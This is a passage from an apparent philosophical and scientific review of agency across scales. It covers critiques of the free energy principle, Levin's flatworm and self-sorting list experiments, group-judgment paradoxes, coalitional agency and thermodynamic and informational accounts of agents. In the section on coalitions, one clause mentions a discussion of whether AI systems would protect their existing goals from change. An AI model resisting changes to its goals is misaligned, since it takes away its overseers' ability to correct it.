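The step from limited influence to statistical independence is questionable. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that different definitions of the blanket in Friston's earlier work are not equivalent, and gave counterexamples to some of the later steps. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied simple linear systems and found that the required conditions hold for only a narrow range of them. The conditions usually fail for systems in which sensing and acting work differently, as they do in living things.

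The stone's surface is not a perfect blanket, even though heat from the air reaches the core only through it. If the surface is at 15 degrees and the core is at 18, the stone has probably been cooling, so the air is probably colder than it would be with the same surface temperature and a core at 12. The core temperature therefore gives extra information about the air temperature, even to someone who knows the surface temperature. In a linear model, the air temperature wanders around an average, the surface follows the air, and the core follows the surface, all at the same rate and with no other noise. For a fixed surface temperature, the correlation between air and core in this model is about −0.58, whereas the blanket condition requires zero.

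Friston and colleagues have replied in two ways. They add conditions on the circulating part of the flow that exclude such cases, and they consider whole histories instead of single moments. Given the starting state and a complete record of the surface temperature, knowing about the core adds no information about the air, because the surface was the only route between them. The second reply also works for systems without a steady state. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) warns that criticism of work from before 2022 may miss this change.

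The reply that adds conditions may make the principle exclude many of the organisms it was supposed to describe. If the principle is instead applied to histories, limited influence is enough, so the stone qualifies, along with almost everything else that has a surface.

Aguilera and colleagues also object to the use of averages. The principle is about how the average internal state for a given blanket state changes, but Friston treats this as the average of the changes in internal states. If a cloud passes and the surface suddenly warms, the average core temperature for the new surface temperature is immediately higher, but the actual core takes hours to reach it. Friston and colleagues describe the internal state as chasing a moving target, moving quickly toward the average and slowly along with it. This description fits well if the blanket changes slowly compared with the inside, which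 is not true of every system.

### Whether the principle predicts anything

Byrnes objects that the free energy principle cannot be false, so no one can use it to work out what a particular organism does. He imagines a very simple organism in a perfectly uniform environment. It keeps itself intact, so the principle applies to it, but it has no need to learn anything. The principle therefore cannot imply that organisms learn about their surroundings, although its supporters often write as if it did.

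Friston and colleagues agree that the free energy principle, as a piece of mathematics, is not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which people can use to calculate the path of a ball but not to learn how to throw one. To make a prediction, a researcher has to add a specific model of how causes in the world produce sensations, and that model can be wrong.

Byrnes accepts that a tautology can be useful. His example is Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries in the laws of physics with conserved quantities, and which physicists keep encountering whether they want to or not. He denies that free energy is useful in this way, and illustrates the point with a thermostat connected to a heater. He asks what happens if the thermostat's spring is sticky, if the heater runs only when two thermostats both signal for heat, or if it can turn on only once an hour.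 People who think of a feedback loop can answer easily. Byrnes bets that it is much harder for someone who thinks of the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. He adds that a weather-forecasting computer makes predictions in a sense that the thermostat does not, and that using one word for both hides what is special about planning.

*A reply to Byrnes* argues that feedback loops are easy to analyse when an engineer has designed them, but that brains and trained neural networks are messier and need more general tools. It cites an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish received signals from a simulated game of Pong and could affect the game. The neurons appeared to learn within five minutes, and the experimenters had used ideas from active inference to design the feedback. This is better evidence for a hypothesis about neurons than for the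 free energy principle, because a failure to learn would not have required anyone to give up the mathematics of Markov blankets.

The reply also concedes that the free energy principle relates internal states to what is happening outside now, whereas an agent needs preferences about the future. The reply describes the usual step from one to the other as unconvincing, and favors treating active inference as a separate theory of agency inspired by the principle.

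A related worry is whether the word "inference" is justified. Statisticians use free energy to improve an estimate by reducing its divergence from the correct distribution. In the 2022 version of the principle, Friston and colleagues define the belief from the most likely internal state so that this divergence is zero. Reducing free energy then just means moving toward more probable states. They ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing", and answer that the thing's most likely path obeys the same equations as a Bayesian filter, which engineers use to track something they cannot observe directly, using noisy measurements. The shared equations make this more than a loose analogy, but they do not show that anything uses the state of a stone's core as an estimate, as an engineer uses a filter's output.

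### Which things plan

Some of Friston's recent work distinguishes between kinds of things that have blankets. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) calls any such thing a particle, whatever its size. Beni and Friston use its categories to distinguish people from cups of tea. A conservative particle has active states and almost no random noise in its own states, so it follows a predictable path. A strange particle also has actions that do not directly affect its internal states. Those actions can affect its internal states only through its senses, so its model of the world has to include them among the causes of what it senses.

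A strange particle behaves as if it were choosing actions with low expected free energy:

$$G=\text{expected cost}-\text{expected information gain}$$

The surprisal of an experience is −ln p. Beni and Friston describe a woman who sips her tea to test it before drinking. Suppose she scalds herself 1% of the times she drinks tea, and thinks this cup is as likely as not to be too hot. A scald has a surprisal of 4.6 and a safe drink has a surprisal of 0.01. If she gulps the tea, her expected surprisal is about 2.31. She also learns how hot it is, and subtracting the value of that information, ln 2 or 0.69, gives a G of 1.61. If she waits, G is 0.01. A careful sip that is sure not to scald her has a surprisal of only 0.01 and gives the same information as a gulp, so its G is −0.68, the lowest of the three, and she should sip.

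The cup does nothing like this, since how fast it cools depends only on the present difference in temperature between the tea and the room. Beni and Friston argue that evolution and the weather also lack foresight, however well evolution's results fit their circumstances. They measure agency by how far into the future a system's model extends. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives some independent support for a distinction of this kind, because it holds only for agents with goals beyond the next moment.

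This account of agency is much more plausible than the bare principle, but less scale-free. Beni and Friston suggest that a single cell may lack the advanced kind of agency, while Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent. The account also raises a new version of the question about stones, since someone has to show that the system contains a model of its future and does not merely behave as if it did.

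The definition of cost is also weak, because it treats what usually happens to a system as what the system prefers. Someone with chronic pain is usually in pain, so the definition implies that a day without pain is costly to her, which is absurd. A defender could measure what is usual over the history of a species instead of one life. But the preferences would then seem to belong to the species rather than to her, and an agent should be able to want something that neither she nor her ancestors ever had.

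### Finding blankets in data

Until recently, most researchers decided where a blanket was before they did any calculations. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, present an algorithm that looks for blankets in recordings of many small parts moving or changing. It labels each part as inside an object, on its boundary or in its environment, while looking for simple laws that govern the object as a whole. A part's label can change over time, so the algorithm can follow things that exchange matter with their surroundings, such as a flame moving along a fuse. Beck and Ramstead report that it labelled the parts correctly in simple simulations, including a burning fuse, a cell and Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging balls).

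This partly answers Bruineberg and colleagues, because the boundary is determined by the movements in the data rather than by a researcher's intuition about skins and membranes. The result still depends on which parts someone recorded and which kinds of laws the algorithm can consider. The algorithm also finds objects whether or not they are agents, picking out a burning fuse as readily as a cell, so identifying which of them has a goal requires another test.

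## Agents made of smaller agents

Some agents have parts that also look like agents. A white blood cell chases a bacterium by following chemical traces, much as the bacterium follows them to food, and Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent. The white blood cell is also part of a person, who may be part of a firm. A scale-free theory should describe cells, people and firms in the same terms and explain how the goals of the parts relate to the goals of the whole.

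### Goals of different sizes

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) compares agents by the size of their goals. A goal here is a state that a system spends energy to reach and to restore after a disturbance, and its size is how far it extends in space and time. A microbe follows whatever chemical gradient is next to it. A rat remembers more and plans a little, but it can't work toward something that will happen two months from now in the next town. People can devote their lives to the future of the planet. The range of a system's senses doesn't affect this measure, since a telescope collects light from distant galaxies but has no goals that concern them.

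The extent of a goal is a poor guide to agency on its own. A thermostat in a cathedral regulates a much larger space than one in a bedroom, but it is no more of an agent. Levin also counts the complexity of a goal, but he calls the scheme only semi-quantitative and gives no formula for combining complexity with extent.

Levin judges how much agency a system has by which way of treating it lets us predict and control it most efficiently. For example, a trainer with a bag of grain can teach a pigeon to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about neurons. Getting the same result by controlling the bird's neurons one by one is far beyond present technology, so it is more efficient to treat the pigeon as a learner. Thermodynamics already explains everything a thermos flask does, so nothing is gained by treating the flask as something that knows whether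 to keep its contents hot or cold. Levin accepts that these estimates depend on the observer and may change with new experiments.

He rejects any sharp line between real and merely apparent goals, and calls simple feedback circuits like the thermostat the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He argues that evolution never produced a creature with true preferences from parents that had none, and that engineers could build robots containing any proportion of living cells. These are good reasons to doubt that agency begins at an exact point, but they don't show that even the simplest things have some. Similarly, a single grain of sand isn't a heap, even though there is no exact number of grains at which a heap begins.

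Levin thinks that a whole agent guides its parts by changing which options are easiest for them. He compares this to someone who locks the refrigerator at night and hides the key, so that her hungrier midnight self will find it easier to go back to bed. Each cell in a body can likewise follow its local gradients without understanding the larger goal, which is why anyone who looks closely enough at a decision sees only mechanism. He hypothesizes that when an organ is growing in the wrong place, its cells send out stress signals, and the cells around it move aside because this reduces the stress they receive, so no single cell would need a plan of the body.

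### Flatworms with two heads

Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. A fragment from the middle normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. Its cells have voltages across their membranes and pass electrical signals to one another through channels called gap junctions.

In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut off the heads and tails of planarians and briefly disrupted these signals in the remaining trunks. The Allen Institute reported that 25% of the worms grew two heads and 72% grew one. When the researchers cut the one-headed worms again, they got two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio as before, although they had at first taken the one-headed worms to be unaffected.

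The two-headed form also lasts. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a review of such experiments, describes worms that kept regrowing two heads when researchers cut them again in plain water, long after the drug had left their tissues. The worms' genes had not changed. *Bioelectric networks* adds that another intervention can restore the one-headed pattern.

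According to The Scientist, Levin interprets the result to mean that the experimenters had changed the body plan that the worm regenerates toward, so that it no longer matched the worm's present body. A one-headed worm with this hidden change would then be like a room at 20 degrees just after someone has turned the thermostat to 22.

An ordinary electrical switch would account for much of this. Let v be a voltage, measured from the midpoint between two stable values and in suitable units, and suppose that

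$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v-v^3$$

The voltage can rest at −1 or at +1. If something pushes it from −1 to just above 0, it continues to +1 by itself and stays there after the push ends. *Bioelectric memory*, a modelling study of frog egg cells and mammalian cells, concludes that certain ion channels can give a cell two stable voltages in this way. If the voltage at a wound determines whether a head grows there, and a switch like this controls that voltage, two-headed worms should keep producing two-headed worms with no change in their genes, and a second push should be able to reverse the effect.

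The one-headed worms are harder to explain. If the switch had only two positions, they had presumably returned to normal, and cutting them again should have produced hardly any two-headed worms. A mechanistic account needs a third lasting state, close to a tipping point, from which small random differences lead about a quarter of the fragments to grow two heads. But a stored target doesn't predict that fraction either, since a target of one head or of two would more naturally give the same result every time.

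Durant and her colleagues think that the worm stores the change as a pattern of voltages across its body, which is a mechanism, so the experiment does not require choosing between goals and mechanisms. Talking about goals was useful mainly because it suggested looking for a setting that experimenters could change without altering the genes.

Another experiment by Levin's group is better evidence that tissues correct errors. The researchers made tadpoles whose eyes, nostrils and jaws were in the wrong places. Most still became largely normal frogs, because the organs moved along unusual routes, sometimes overshooting and coming back. This rules out a fixed sequence of movements, which would have produced a scrambled frog, but it is compatible with many other mechanisms. For example, an organ that keeps moving until the chemical signals around it reach a certain balance will also end up in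 the right place from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

### Numbers that sort themselves

A marble stuck in a small dip in the side of a bowl can't roll uphill to get out, even though that would let it reach the bottom. Levin follows the psychologist William James in treating the ability to take such detours as a mark of intelligence. A more intelligent system can move away from its goal for a while to get closer later. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for this ability in a system too simple to contain an undiscovered mechanism.

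Zhang and colleagues used lists of 100 numbers in random order. In an ordinary sorting program, one procedure inspects the whole list and moves the numbers. They instead gave each number, which they call a cell, its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. In insertion sort, a cell moves only to the left, and only once the cells on its left are in order. In selection sort, each cell has a target position, which is initially the leftmost. The cell moves there unless a smaller number already occupies it, in which case the target shifts one place to the right.

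They also "froze" some cells, which then could not start a swap. The lists with a rule for each cell ended with fewer errors than the ordinary programs. Bubble sort averaged no errors with one frozen cell that others could still move, and 2.64 with three. This advantage of spreading control among the parts follows directly from the rules, since each working cell keeps following its rule whatever happens elsewhere in the list.

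The evidence for detours depends on how one measures progress. Zhang and colleagues measured sortedness, the number of cells larger than the cell just before them. When sortedness fell and then rose again, they divided the net gain by the size of the fall and called the result delayed gratification. Average delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three for bubble sort, and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They argue that random wandering would not increase with the number of obstacles, so the cells must be backtracking in response to them.

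A list of four numbers shows what can produce such a fall. The last column gives the number of pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that are not neighbours.

| List | Neighbours in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first swap, of 4 and 1, lowers sortedness from 2 to 1. The next two raise it to 3, so delayed gratification is (2 − 1)/1 = 1. But the number of pairs in the wrong order falls at every step, so by that measure the list never moves away from the goal. This is always true of the cell versions of bubble and insertion sort, even with frozen cells, because a cell only swaps with a neighbour that is on the wrong side of it, and each swap corrects exactly one pair. The rising figures show that obstacles affect the path the list takes, but they don't show that the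 cells give something up now for a later gain.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed cells with different rules. No cell could detect another's rule, yet cells with the same rule tended to gather partway through the sorting. The proportion of cells next to one of their own kind began and ended at 0.5. For comparison, the researchers ran mixtures in which the two kinds differed only in name.

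| Mixture | Highest proportion, same rule under two names | Highest proportion, different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Insertion and selection | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The middle column is the right baseline, because even a curve that fluctuates at random around 0.5 has a highest point above 0.5. The effect of using different rules is therefore between 0.04 and 0.12. It is smallest for bubble and insertion sort, which need similar numbers of swaps (around 2,450 and 2,480), while selection sort needs only about 1,100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that faster cells reach their places first and so cluster until the slower ones catch up. They tested this with repeated numbers, so that cells with the same value could stay in any order. The clusters then lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection sort, as the explanation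 predicts.

Zhang and colleagues say that there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. They think the results show how hard it is to foresee what even simple rules will do. This is fair, but a surprising result is not necessarily a goal. On Levin's own account, pursuing a goal requires a way to measure the present state, store a target and reduce the difference. A planarian may have all of these, but the list being sorted has no part that measures how well ordered it is.

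### When a group disagrees with its members

Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that sort upward with cells that sort downward. None of these lists became fully sorted upward. They settled at between 38% and 74% sortedness, depending on the cells' rules. Each cell had a clear aim, but the list had no aim that combined them. A court or a company usually can't settle into such a mixture, because other people need to know what it has decided.

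Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have studied how groups can form judgments of their own. In their best-known kind of case, three people vote on p, on q, and on "p and q". For example, three judges might vote on whether there was a valid contract (p), whether the defendant broke it (q), and whether both are true, in which case the defendant has to pay.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
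| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when every judge on a court is consistent, most can accept p, most can accept q, and most can reject "p and q". A person who held those three views would be contradicting herself, so a court that simply adopts the majority view on each question will sometimes contradict itself.

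This is not a peculiarity of majority voting. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no voting rule for such connected questions can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It settles each question solely by the votes on that question, and in the same way for every question.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.

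A group that wants to be consistent must therefore give up one of the others. The judges could vote only on p and q and deduce the rest. The court would then find against the defendant, although two of the three judges think he should not have to pay.

The court's verdict still supervenes on the judges' views and the voting rule, since it could not have been different unless they had been. But it doesn't depend only on what the judges think the verdict should be. If judges B and C had both rejected p and rejected q, the vote on "p and q" would still have been one to two, but the court would have found for the defendant. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent can have views of its own without being mysterious. An individualist can correctly reply that people invented the voting rule and carry it out, but we would still get this case wrong if we explained the verdict only by how many judges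 favoured it.

The procedure also gives judge B a reason to lie. She believes there was a contract but thinks the defendant should not have to pay. If she votes against p, p loses two to one and she gets the verdict she wants. A theory of agents made of agents has to allow for parts that act strategically within the whole.

### Coalitions and utility

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, put this problem at the centre of a 2025 proposal for a scale-free theory of agency. He had introduced the idea in an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, which discussed whether AI systems would protect their existing goals from change.

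In economics and decision theory, an ideal agent maximises expected utility. For each available action, it multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by that outcome's utility, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, if several such agents merge into one, the merged agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. An agent made of expected utility maximisers can therefore be one itself, but Ngo argues that the smaller agents would have little reason to join it.

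His example is two agents, Alice and Bob, whose utility is simply the amount of cake they have. Suppose that there are ten cakes and Alice gets a of them. With weights w_A and w_B, the merged agent's utility is

$$U=w_A\,a+w_B\,(10-a)=10\,w_B+(w_A-w_B)\,a$$

If Alice's weight is larger than Bob's, U is highest when she gets all ten cakes, and vice versa. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets what, and the slightest incentive could make it give everything to either of them. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. It also can't prefer a coin toss to both outcomes, because the expected utility of a toss is the average of the two results and can't exceed the better one. If Alice and Bob toss a coin anyway, the loser has an incentive to back out.

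Ngo proposes that Alice and Bob should agree on a procedure for making decisions, ideally one where following it honestly is each one's best option. If they are sharing a cake, for example, one can cut it and the other choose, which gives the cutter a reason to cut evenly. But this works perfectly only if the cutter doesn't know the other's tastes. If Alice is cutting and knows that Bob cares only about the icing, she can leave him slightly more of it and keep most of the sponge. Bargaining over procedures also helps because nobody can list in advance every decision that a lasting group will face.

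Ngo also approaches the question from active inference. He thinks this theory makes one level special, because it treats an agent as cooperative inside and strategic toward others. He proposes instead that the parts of an agent compete under set rules. They would settle what to believe through a prediction market, in which traders profit by correcting wrong probabilities, and they would choose plans by auction and values by voting. The market prices could then be described as the whole agent's beliefs, and the results of the votes as its goals. Ngo conjectures that ideal bargaining between utility maximisers would often lead to much the same arrangement, but he has not proved this and calls the work vague and tentative.

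In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that the cake example depends on an unusual kind of utility. Most people value a tenth cake less than a first. If Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes they get, a merged agent that weights them equally prefers giving them five each (total utility 4.47) to giving one of them all ten (3.16).

The reader added that the merger can make sense even in Ngo's version. Suppose a budget buys ten cakes for whichever of the two is cheaper to supply, or eight for the other, and neither knows in advance which they will be. Each gets 4.5 cakes on average if they split the budget, but 5 if all of it goes to the cheaper one. Ngo replied that this deal would reward lying about costs, and that whoever turned out to be more expensive would have a reason to break it.

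Another reader argued that merging agents should at least want a deal that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for the other. Mergers that achieve this produce expected utility maximisers, perhaps after a single coin toss to decide which one. This argument is strong if the parties can foresee their options and bind themselves to the result, while Ngo's case is strongest when they can do neither. They therefore disagree largely about which idealisations a theory of agency should make. A third reader saw no need for agents to be built from smaller ones, since a single agent could decide to consult others and do what their coalition would endorse.

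### What stays the same from one scale to another

*Hierarchical Agency*, an online essay about AI alignment, requires a scale-free theory to have the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent. A court with a consistent set of views comes closer. Harsanyi's theorem meets the requirement, since the parts and the whole all maximise expected utility, but Ngo argues that the whole is unstable. Ngo's own coalitions meet it only if every member is itself a coalition, made of members that are also coalitions, and so on. This nesting has to stop at some level, because parts as simple as molecules can't hold the auctions that such coalitions use.

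Levin has shown most clearly that biologists can use one vocabulary for cells, tissues and animals, and that doing so suggests new experiments. He compares this to Newton's use of one word, gravity, for what makes objects fall on Earth and keeps the moon in its orbit. But Newton also had a formula that gave the right numbers for both. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, and its acceleration toward the Earth is about 60², or 3,600, times smaller, as the formula predicts. Nobody can yet put the goals of a planarian's cells into a formula and calculate how many heads the worm will grow. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), who is sympathetic to the project, says that researchers have not yet integrated observations like Levin's into a systematic explanatory framework.

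Some of the mathematics applies at any size. Harsanyi's and List and Pettit's results hold for any parts that meet their assumptions, whether people, firms or committees, and the mathematics of free energy applies even more widely. However, List and Pettit's theorem is about how a whole can fail to resemble its parts. A theory could use the same mathematics at every level and still imply that groups of agents are often not agents themselves.

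Far fewer systems share mechanisms. Ion channels and gap junctions carry electrical signals in a planarian's body and in brains, so the comparison between regrowing a head and remembering something may be more than a metaphor. These mechanisms do not extend to a firm, whose members coordinate through wages, contracts and votes.

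## Energy, records and self-maintenance

An algorithmic description of a thermostat specifies when the switch should open and close. It leaves out the current that runs the boiler, the metal strip that has to stay flexible, and the person who replaces the device when it wears out. Describing a court by its voting rule, or an animal by its goals and its model of a maze, leaves out the same kinds of thing. Every actual agent uses energy, stores information in some material, and eventually breaks down. If agency is best stated as an algorithm, these facts matter only because something has to run the algorithm. But several physicists and biologists think at least one of these facts is part of what makes a system an agent.

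### Choice and the growth of entropy

Rovelli (2020) argues in *Agency in Physics* that calling something an agent means ignoring part of its physics. For example, a gas gets hotter when someone compresses it, and air gets hotter in the same way when wind pushes it down a mountainside. The person and the wind both count as agents here because the description starts with the push and leaves out its cause. In this broad sense, a meteorite is also an agent in a theory of the Moon's surface.

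Rovelli is mainly interested in what he calls independent agents, whose internal dynamics are too complex for us to reconstruct. His example is a man deciding whether to open a door. A coarse description of the man and his surroundings may predict most of what happens, but it can't predict his choice, because the same macrostate contains some microstates that lead to an open door and others that lead to a closed one. The microstates may still follow deterministic laws, even though the macrostate doesn't determine the outcome.

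Choices affect the future and not the past, which is puzzling because the basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. A film of two colliding balls still obeys those laws when played backwards. The exception is the second law of thermodynamics, by which entropy tends to grow. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microstates a macrostate contains. Rovelli concludes that choosing must increase entropy, and gives a simple model of how this could work.

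In the model, a warm body (the agent) occasionally interacts with one of N cooler parts of its surroundings. It passes an amount of heat Q to that part, which stays warmer than the others for a while. The agent has then selected one of N alternatives and left a record of the selection, which amounts to log₂ N bits of information. Rovelli argues that this information has to come from the growth of entropy. If T_a and T_w are the temperatures of the agent and the world, and k is Boltzmann's constant, the condition in ordinary units is

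$$\log_2 N<\frac{Q}{k\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_a}\right)$$

If the two temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the agent cannot select anything. For an agent at 310 kelvin, about body temperature, and surroundings at 300 kelvin, a choice between two alternatives requires about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. A resting person gives off around 100 joules every second, so this condition places almost no limit on human choices.

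The model may explain why a world with the same temperature throughout would contain no agents, but it is a poor model of choosing. Chance determines which part receives the heat, and nothing in the model favours one part over another, so the process is much like a hot stone rolling into one of a hundred puddles.

Rovelli's treatment of reasons takes him further from Dennett. If a person's values and knowledge determine what she will do, or a chess program's rules determine its move, then the coarse description is closed, and he holds that the choice produces no entropy. His condition therefore applies only to choices that beliefs and goals leave open. Dennett looks for agents where beliefs and goals predict behaviour well, as they do for a commuter who always catches the 8:15. Under Rovelli's condition, that commuter is a poor example of an independent agent.

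Rovelli more helpfully compares agency to memory. The world leaves a trace on a system when the system forms a memory, and the system leaves a trace on the world when it acts. Both require something initially out of equilibrium and a material stable enough to hold the trace. When we describe a system algorithmically, we take this stability for granted by assuming that a stored value will still be there at the next step.

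### Modelling the surroundings

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that Rovelli's broad notion of agency hardly differs from interaction. They propose that an agent is a system that processes information, models its surroundings, and uses the model in later interactions. The simplest models just sort incoming data into categories. More complex agents have feedback among their models, then stored histories that influence their responses, and finally models of situations they have never met.

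Requiring a system to use its model helps explain why the stone's core does not represent the temperature of the air. Similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain why one thing is a model of the other and not the reverse. Barzegar and colleagues argue that action settles this, because a model represents the surroundings when the agent relies on it to deal with them. The stone never uses its core in this way.

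Their threshold for agency is still very low. They say a system without parts cannot be an agent, because it has no internal structure for organising information. But whether something has parts depends on the theory we use to describe it. An atom can qualify if we treat it as a collection of particles, but not if we treat it as a single unit. They even allow that an electron could be an agent, if it sorts its interactions by its position and its spin (a quantum property with two possible values). They concede this is counterintuitive, and suggest either grading agents by the complexity of their models or raising the threshold.

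An electron seems to do nothing with its categories except respond differently to different forces, which everything does. Anyone who doesn't want to count it as an agent has to explain how using information differs from merely reacting to a cause.

### Information that helps a system persist

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information a system needs about its surroundings to continue existing. They treat any other information the system has about its surroundings as mere correlation.

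They illustrate the idea by imagining moving things around at random. Rocks in different fields have some correlation with those fields. Swapping the rocks destroys that correlation, but hardly any more of them will have crumbled after a year. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm sea under cool air will be much the same an hour later. But birds that have hidden food, and remember where, will be more likely to die within the year if someone moves them to other forests. A thermostat is like the rocks, because if we swapped it with one from another room, its reading would be wrong for a few minutes but it would last just as long.

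To make this exact, let p(x₀, y₀) be the joint probability of the initial states of the system and its surroundings. Full scrambling replaces it with p(x₀)p(y₀), which keeps the probabilities for each side but removes any connection between them. Both versions then run for a time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well the system has persisted by its viability V, which they define as the negative of the entropy S of its final state, X_τ. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. If its possible states have spread out widely, it is therefore probably dead. The value of the information is the loss of viability that scrambling causes:

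$$\Delta V=V_{\text{actual}}-V_{\text{scrambled}}=S_{\text{scrambled}}(X_\tau)-S_{\text{actual}}(X_\tau)$$

Some of the system's information may be useless, so they also scramble selectively. A rule φ sorts the states of the surroundings into groups, and the system loses its information about differences within each group. The amount of semantic information is the least that can remain without any change in viability:

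$$I_{\text{semantic}}=\min_{\varphi}\,I\big(X_0;\varphi(Y_0)\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad V_\varphi=V_{\text{actual}}$$

In their worked example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five positions, and food is equally likely to be at any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It moves toward the position it has as its target, and eats if it comes within one position of the food. If the food is at position 2, 3 or 4, it is already within reach, so the agent does not need to know which of the three it is. Grouping them leaves

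$$-\big(0.6\log_2 0.6+2\times0.2\log_2 0.2\big)\approx1.37\text{ bits}$$

which is about 59% of what the agent knows. If we scramble everything, the agent heads for a random position and, by these rules, misses the food 24% of the time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate that the loss of viability after five steps is 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information. The loss is so large because an agent that starves can end up in a huge number of different states. The figure therefore depends heavily on how the modeller describes being dead.

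The energy gained by using information can also far exceed the energy needed to acquire it. At room temperature, acquiring one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If that bit tells an animal which of two places contains a hamburger with a million joules of energy, the animal gains half a million joules more on average than it would by guessing.

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager. It burns fuel at a steady rate, detects food within a certain distance, and heads toward it in a straight line. They measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime, and scrambled its information by adding noise to its sense of direction. The noise η runs from 0 for a perfect sensor to 1 for a useless one, and each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits. In 10,000 simulations at each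 of 200 noise levels, the forager's lifetime barely changed until the noise reached a critical level, then fell sharply.

Geometry suggests why there is a threshold. If the forager detects food 10 metres away and can collect anything within 1 metre of its path, an error in direction of up to 5.7 degrees makes no difference. This corresponds to a noise level of about 0.032, or 5 bits for each detection. A perfect sensor would provide infinitely many bits, but the forager could use only about five of them.

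Semantic information also provides the asymmetry missing from the free energy principle. A bacterium needs information about its surroundings to survive, but the surroundings don't need information about the bacterium. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. They hope researchers could find agents by searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximize semantic information. This would answer part of Abel and colleagues' argument, because the search would replace some of the choices that make up a frame.

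The scientist would still have to choose how to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use entropy, but they point out that humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so the measure does not show whether a system has kept its identity. They defend it by saying that it applies to any physical system and that an agent has to survive to achieve almost any other goal.

But people sometimes have goals that conflict with survival. A mother who runs into a burning house because she knows her child is upstairs would probably live longer if someone scrambled that knowledge. Her knowledge therefore has negative value by this measure, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret as a way of being mistaken about the world. Yet she is right about where her child is, and she is clearly acting for a goal. A chess program's information about the board does nothing to keep the computer running, so none of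 it is semantic by this measure, although the program uses it to choose moves that help it win. The measure seems better suited to bacteria than to the mother or the chess program.

### Why deliberation needs copies

Some agents also compare what would happen if they acted differently. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) make this a condition of agency in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

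Suppose a woman is deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. She thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and she values the exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she takes the bus if its expected utility is higher. To compare the two, she has to use her mental model of the morning twice, once for each option. Adlam and colleagues describe this as copying. An algorithm can do it by reading the same variable twice, which seems trivial.

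Quantum theory does not generally allow it. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1 in a measurement. Suppose that a machine correctly copies 0 to 00 and 1 to 11. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they act on each part of a superposition separately. Given the superposition, the machine therefore produces

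$$\alpha|00\rangle+\beta|11\rangle$$

whereas two genuine copies would be

$$\alpha^2|00\rangle+\alpha\beta|01\rangle+\alpha\beta|10\rangle+\beta^2|11\rangle$$

The two results match only if α or β is zero. According to the no-cloning theorem, no process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A machine can still copy states from a known set of mutually exclusive alternatives, such as 0 and 1.

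Adlam and colleagues consider a purely quantum system, in which no measurements take place and no interactions with the surroundings favour one set of states over others. Such a system cannot copy an unknown state of its surroundings into a model. It can remove the state and store it, but the model then describes something that is no longer there. For the same reason, the system cannot copy the model to try out two actions.

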